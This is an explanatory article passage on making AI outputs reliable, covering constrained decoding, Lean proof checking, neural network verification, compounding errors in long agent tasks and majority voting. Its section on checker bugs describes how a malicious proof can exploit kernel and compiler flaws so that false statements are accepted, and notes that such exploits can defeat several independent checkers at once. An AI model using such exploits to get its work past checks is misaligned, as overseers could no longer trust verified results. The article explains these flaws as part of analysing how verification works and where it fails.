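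Before that, many developers asked the model again when its output did not match the required format. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of matching, the chance that every attempt failed would be about 8% for five attempts and 0.6% for ten. A program that checks finished outputs also blocks every malformed one, but it may have nothing left to pass on.

### A valid form with a wrong value

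In the last row of the table, the model has a 1.1% chance of adding a zero and ordering at least 30 mugs. The grammar cannot prevent this, because 30 is also a whole number.

Blocking tokens can even turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the customer asks for a dozen mugs, and the model writes `1` and then gives "dozen" a probability of 80%, `2` a probability of 15% and the closing bracket 5%. "1 dozen" would have been the right quantity in an invalid format. Once the program blocks "dozen", the model writes 12 about 75% of the time and orders a single mug the other 25%.

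If the customer forgets to say how many mugs they want, a schema that requires a number also forces the model to make one up, even if it would otherwise have written "I don't know". The designer can avoid this by letting the field be empty. A schema with room only for the final answer removes the written steps that help a transformer with tasks such as tracking a long series of swaps.

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If the model hits a length limit after `{"mugs":3`, every token so far fits the grammar, but the text is not valid JSON. The shop's software must treat such an output as a failure.

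### Filters learned from a model's mistakes

Some formats are so complicated that a full grammar is hard to write, although a program can check the finished text. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) proposes learning simpler filters from the mistakes a model makes. Its algorithm, PALLA, relies on the observation that a model's errors cluster around certain kinds of failure.

PALLA first lets the model write a small set of unrestricted samples. A program called an *oracle* then sorts them into valid and invalid. If the oracle also reports what went wrong, PALLA groups the invalid samples by type of error and learns a separate filter for each group. These *prefix filters* apply to the beginning of an output, so they can stop an error before the model has finished writing.

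A filter learned this way has no basis for blocking a kind of error missing from the samples, and a small set of samples will usually miss a rare kind. Learned filters alone can therefore make errors rarer but, unlike a complete grammar, do not guarantee a valid output. The developer can still run the oracle on every finished output and discard those that fail.

### What a proof checker guarantees

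Mathematical proofs can also be written in a form that a program can check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales began a project in 2003 to check the proof by computer. The project finished in 2014.

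Many mathematicians and AI companies now use *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One large part of Lean translates what a person or a model has written into a much simpler formal language. A small part, the *kernel*, then checks every step against fixed logical rules. For example, if a theorem applies only to positive numbers, the kernel rejects any proof that applies it to a number without proving that the number is positive.

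Unless it has a bug, the proof checker Lean rejects every faulty proof a model writes. This doesn't make the model any better at mathematics, and the model may never find a correct proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two.

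These withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean. All three come from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error would probably have been in one of those even if Lean made no difference. A stronger reason to expect fewer errors in checked proofs is that the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones, which normally includes a step with the wrong sign.

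OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. It had warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

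### Whether the code states the right theorem

A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the code, and someone has to check that this is the statement the mathematician meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

has no solution in positive whole numbers if $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that only says "natural numbers" is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The mistake would come to light when nobody could prove it.

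A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice. If someone accidentally stated a conjecture only for numbers that are both even and odd, Lean would accept a short proof, because no such number exists to be a counterexample.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

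Even reading the statement can take a long time. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the code proves. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most difficult of them. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

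The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has a much shorter statement. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the help of Claude, the company's model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. But the statement takes up one line and uses a definition already in Lean's main library, so a mathematician can check what Alpöge proved without following the proof.

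### The written argument may still be wrong

A correct Lean proof of a theorem does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

A chatbot was given a faulty proof that factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ this equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the chatbot's version might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

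Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. They say that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

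This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also want to reuse a paper's intermediate results, and those could be false even if the main theorem is true.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is also a program, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar discovered one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones (Lean project, release notes for version 4.32.2, 2026). AI systems searching for weaknesses found three more problems of this kind (release notes for version 4.34.0, 2026). The developers fixed all four.

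De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that Lean proofs can be exported to other checkers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug by accident. Nanoda, one of these independent checkers, did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Agreement between checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against deliberate attempts by a person or model to get past them.

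A proof can also depend on more than the kernel. Lean has an option that accepts the result of running compiled code, so using it means trusting the compiler too. The security company Trail of Bits found a case in which Lean's logical definition of an operation returned an empty text while the compiled code returned a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this was enough to produce a very short but worthless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that a command listing the proof's assumptions reveals the extra assumption.

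Alpöge's proof passed these checks. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled it, that every version of the kernel accepted it, and that it depends only on Lean's three standard assumptions.

### Checking a network before it goes into use

Constrained decoding and Lean check each output as a model produces it. For some small networks, a program can instead check the network itself and prove that it will never make a certain error. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

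The prototype used 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. One property Katz and colleagues studied is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance, angle and speed. They proved this for nearly all of the networks. For some other properties, their program found inputs on which a network failed.

A proof can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed, which testing could never do. This is possible because each hidden unit is a *ReLU*, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once you fix which units are on (positive) and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard method can work out whether any input breaks the property.

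Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

$$y = \max(0,\; x - 0.5) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - x).$$

To prove that $y$ is never above 0.5, a program looks for a counterexample in each of four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | $x > 0.5$ | $x - 0.5$, at most 0.5 |
| Off | On | $x < 0.5$ | $0.5 - x$, at most 0.5 |
| Off | Off | $x = 0.5$ | 0 |
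| On | On | None | – |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range, although the program has not tried any value of $x$ individually.

With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Reluplex avoids considering most cases. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and it splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if the repairs are not enough. It also calculates limits on each unit's input. If $x$ had to be at least 0.6 in the small example, the first unit would always be on and the second always off, leaving only one case.

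Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the kind KataGo originally used. Other tools have verified image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but usually for a much narrower property, such as that tiny changes to one particular picture do not alter its label. The network size a tool can handle therefore also depends on the property. Large language models have many thousands of times more weights than those image networks.

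When a property fails, the verifier returns an input that violates it, as the teacher does in Angluin's form of exact learning. Developers can train the network on that input, but they must then verify the network again, because training may have introduced an error elsewhere.

The proof treats numbers as exact, although computers round them, and it covers only the ranges that someone wrote into the property. It does not cover errors caused by a sensor that reports the wrong distance.

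### Errors that no program can recognise

Constrained decoding, proof checking and network verification all require a definition of the error that a program can test. A program can check whether a bracket is missing, whether a step follows from earlier ones, or whether a number can exceed a limit. But it cannot check a model's answer about an obscure person's birthday without a record of the date.

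Developers can sometimes block errors with a rule by choosing a narrower class of errors. A law firm could check every case that a model cites against a complete database of judgments. This would eliminate references to cases that do not exist, but the model could still cite a real case that does not support its argument. Defences against prompt injection make a similar compromise when they check where an email address came from instead of whether its owner is honest.

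For some errors, a complete test is impossible even in principle. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably translate every mathematical text into formal code with the same meaning. The task is harder than the *halting problem* of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. The difficulty comes from ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing. A mathematician can still compare one particular statement with its translation. Miranda (2026) proposes in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier check the answer and a person check the question, since people may be unable to delegate the decision about what they want to know.

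## What a small remaining error rate costs in long tasks

If neither training nor an outside rule removes a class of errors, the harm from those that remain depends on how many steps a task has and how they are connected. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 0.1% of the invoices it processes. In a batch of 1,000 unrelated invoices, about one will be wrong, and that mistake won't affect the others. But if each step builds on the one before, as in a long calculation, a single mistake can ruin the whole result.

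### Errors in a chain of steps

Let $p$ be the chance of an error at each step. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, $n$ steps succeed with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and half of all runs have failed by about step 693. Halving $p$ doubles that length to about 1,386 steps. The longest task that succeeds with probability $s$ has about

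$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{p}$$

steps. The table gives this length for three error rates:

| Error per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that tests of single steps can hide progress. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but can complete tasks ten times as long. However, someone who needs a 99% chance of completing a task, rather than 50%, must accept tasks about 70 times shorter or find a model with an error rate about 70 times lower.

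### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. These figures describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long the models work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

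Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results roughly fit the simple model if each minute of human work counts as a step. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the half-life, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth.

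The measured drop is steeper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 80% horizons of the models tested were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.75 hours.

METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

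Recent data do not fit the rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rule predicts 21% for tasks twice as long, but the estimate was 35%. In March the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where the rule predicts 5%.

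### Tasks that differ in difficulty

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, because tasks differ in difficulty. Results like these do make the failure rate appear to decline, and Ord himself concluded in 2026 that it does.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that half of the tasks are easy. It then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The simple model predicts 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The failure rate seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy.

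Comparing two runs of a task with one run of a task twice as long can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In this example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao proves that this match holds for any mixture of constant failure rates, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length. Two short runs would both succeed more often than one run of twice the length if the failure rate rose during a task, and less often if it fell.

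In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a declining rate. For the five strongest models in an older set of results, the comparison suggested a rising rate. In a newer set, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task continued for longer. Checking this would require testing the same task at several lengths. Human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

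### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

In the simple model, the first error ends the run, so it doesn't matter how the agent behaves afterwards. In practice an agent often continues, and it may do worse because of the error.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. When it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is far higher than the models' error rate on the first turn, so their accuracy on each new turn was falling.

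To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of longer text, which might itself be harder to process, the researchers rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right. As the share of wrong answers rose, the models made more mistakes, including the larger ones. A model trained to continue text is likely to follow a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

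Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to try to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. The models also worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. For models without such training, deleting all but the most recent turns helped. This works only if the recent turns contain everything the model needs, as they do when each turn includes a running total.

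The researchers also read records of failed agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this pattern. In one example, an agent kept rewording the same useless search.

### Repairing mistakes

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can work for much longer. If it repairs each error with probability $r$, the chance at each step of an error that ruins the task falls from $p$ to $p(1-r)$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $r = 90\%$, half of all runs last at least about 6,931 steps instead of 693.

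Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 agent with 32 runs of a later model. The newer agent was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But the study did not measure how often the agents repaired their errors. Agents also still struggled when their environment gave no clear sign that something had gone wrong.

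Telling a model to check its own work is not a dependable substitute for a lower error rate. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their running total every turn, one family of models improved at first, then ran out of room for text and did worse. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

If a reliable checker exists, it can limit how much work an error destroys. Take a task of 1,000 steps with a per-step error rate of $p = 0.1\%$. If the checker runs only at the end, the agent needs 2.7 full attempts on average, or about 2,720 steps. If it runs after every 100 steps and the agent repeats only the blocks that fail, the average is about 1,105 steps. For a task of 10,000 steps, the averages are about 220 million steps with one check at the end and 11,050 with a check after every block.

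### What voting can correct

Without a checker, a system can take a majority vote over several answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is wrong 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. Three votes give the wrong result only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

Voting does not correct errors that all the copies share. Real systems usually have both sorts of error. In the last column of the table, the model is always wrong on 0.1% of the questions, and the rest of its 1% error rate is random:

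| Votes | All errors independent | All errors shared | Mostly independent, 0.1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.10% |

Additional votes quickly remove the random errors but leave the shared ones, which set a minimum error rate. If three votes lower the rate from 1% to 0.12%, five would hardly lower it further.

Sinha and colleagues found that written reasoning helped far more with the running total than voting over sampled answers, which helped only slightly even when the samples together used as many tokens as the reasoning.

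### A million moves without an error

Voting worked much better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks has $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with many more.

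The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. The researchers changed the procedure in three ways.

- **Single moves.** Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that determines the next move. The model returns its move and the new position, which a program passes to the next call. No call sees the history of the game, so earlier wrong answers cannot lead to new ones in the way that Sinha and colleagues observed.
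- **Voting with a lead.** The program keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. Three matching answers settle a move immediately. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.
- **Discarding suspect answers.** The program throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

If there is only one possible wrong answer and errors are independent, the chance that it wins a vote requiring a lead of $k$ is

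$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this is about one in a million for a lead of two and one in a billion for a lead of three. A lead of two would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Each additional vote in the required lead allows a task about 1,000 times longer, so the votes needed per move grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

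The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, and those first three calls accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated the cost for several models beforehand and found that a more advanced reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if it never made a mistake. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle almost for free, but they wanted to know whether language models could follow instructions for that long.

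### The errors that were not independent

Discarding answers mattered mainly because of shared errors. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time and were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. When long answers were accepted and faulty formatting was repaired, both votes were wrong considerably more often than that, and discarding such answers reduced these double errors. Constrained decoding would have forced every answer into the right format and so removed a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

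Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In two of the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and identified disk 14 as the top disk on a peg instead of disk 2. Both answers proposed the same illegal move, but they described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates. The correct answer eventually won. If the model had been more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the correct one on even a single move, more voting would have made failure more certain.

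A preliminary test could easily have missed such a move. The researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with about 300 such moves in the full puzzle.

The perfect run therefore shows that errors became much rarer, but not that they were eliminated. By the same rule, a million correct moves are compatible with an error rate of about three in a million after voting. At that rate, a second run would finish without an error only 5% of the time. The calculated rate of one in a billion is far lower, but it assumes that errors are independent, and move 10,241 shows that they were not fully independent.

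### Tasks that cannot be split up

The method depends on several features of the puzzle. The researchers knew the strategy in advance, every move had one correct answer, a short description of the current position contained everything the next call needed, and the program could compare answers exactly.

The voting depends on small steps. If each call had covered 1,000 moves at the same error rate per move, only 37% of the answers would have been entirely correct. With 10,000 moves per call, the figure would have been 0.005%, and the program would have needed tens of thousands of answers to find one that was correct.

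Many long tasks can't be divided beforehand into steps that each have a single correct answer. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Two good repairs may look completely different, so counting identical answers would not identify a good one. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or models could solve them in parallel.

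In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let models split up a problem themselves and vote on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. But multiplication has a single correct answer and well-known ways of dividing it into steps. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can usefully divide.

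### Choosing between repetition, another model and a person

Before relying on repeated runs to reduce errors, a developer can run the same tasks twice and see whether the errors recur. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 test questions wrong. A second run will repeat about one of those errors if they are independent between runs, and nearly all of them if they are shared.

METR's results show that repeated runs of the same task often succeed or fail together. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition should help only with the mixed third. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's models, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

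If the errors are mostly random, more votes or more attempts are worthwhile. If the same errors recur, the developer needs a method that makes different ones. Rewording the prompt may be enough when a particular text confuses the model. A different model can help with false beliefs, because different models seldom shared them in Tan and colleagues' tests. Models trained on similar text may share more errors on another task, so the developer should also measure how often their errors overlap.

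A person can check the answers on which the votes disagree, which in the Towers of Hanoi would have been a tiny fraction of the million moves. But the votes also agree when they all contain the same error, so the person must also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, and every answer where a single mistake would do too much harm.
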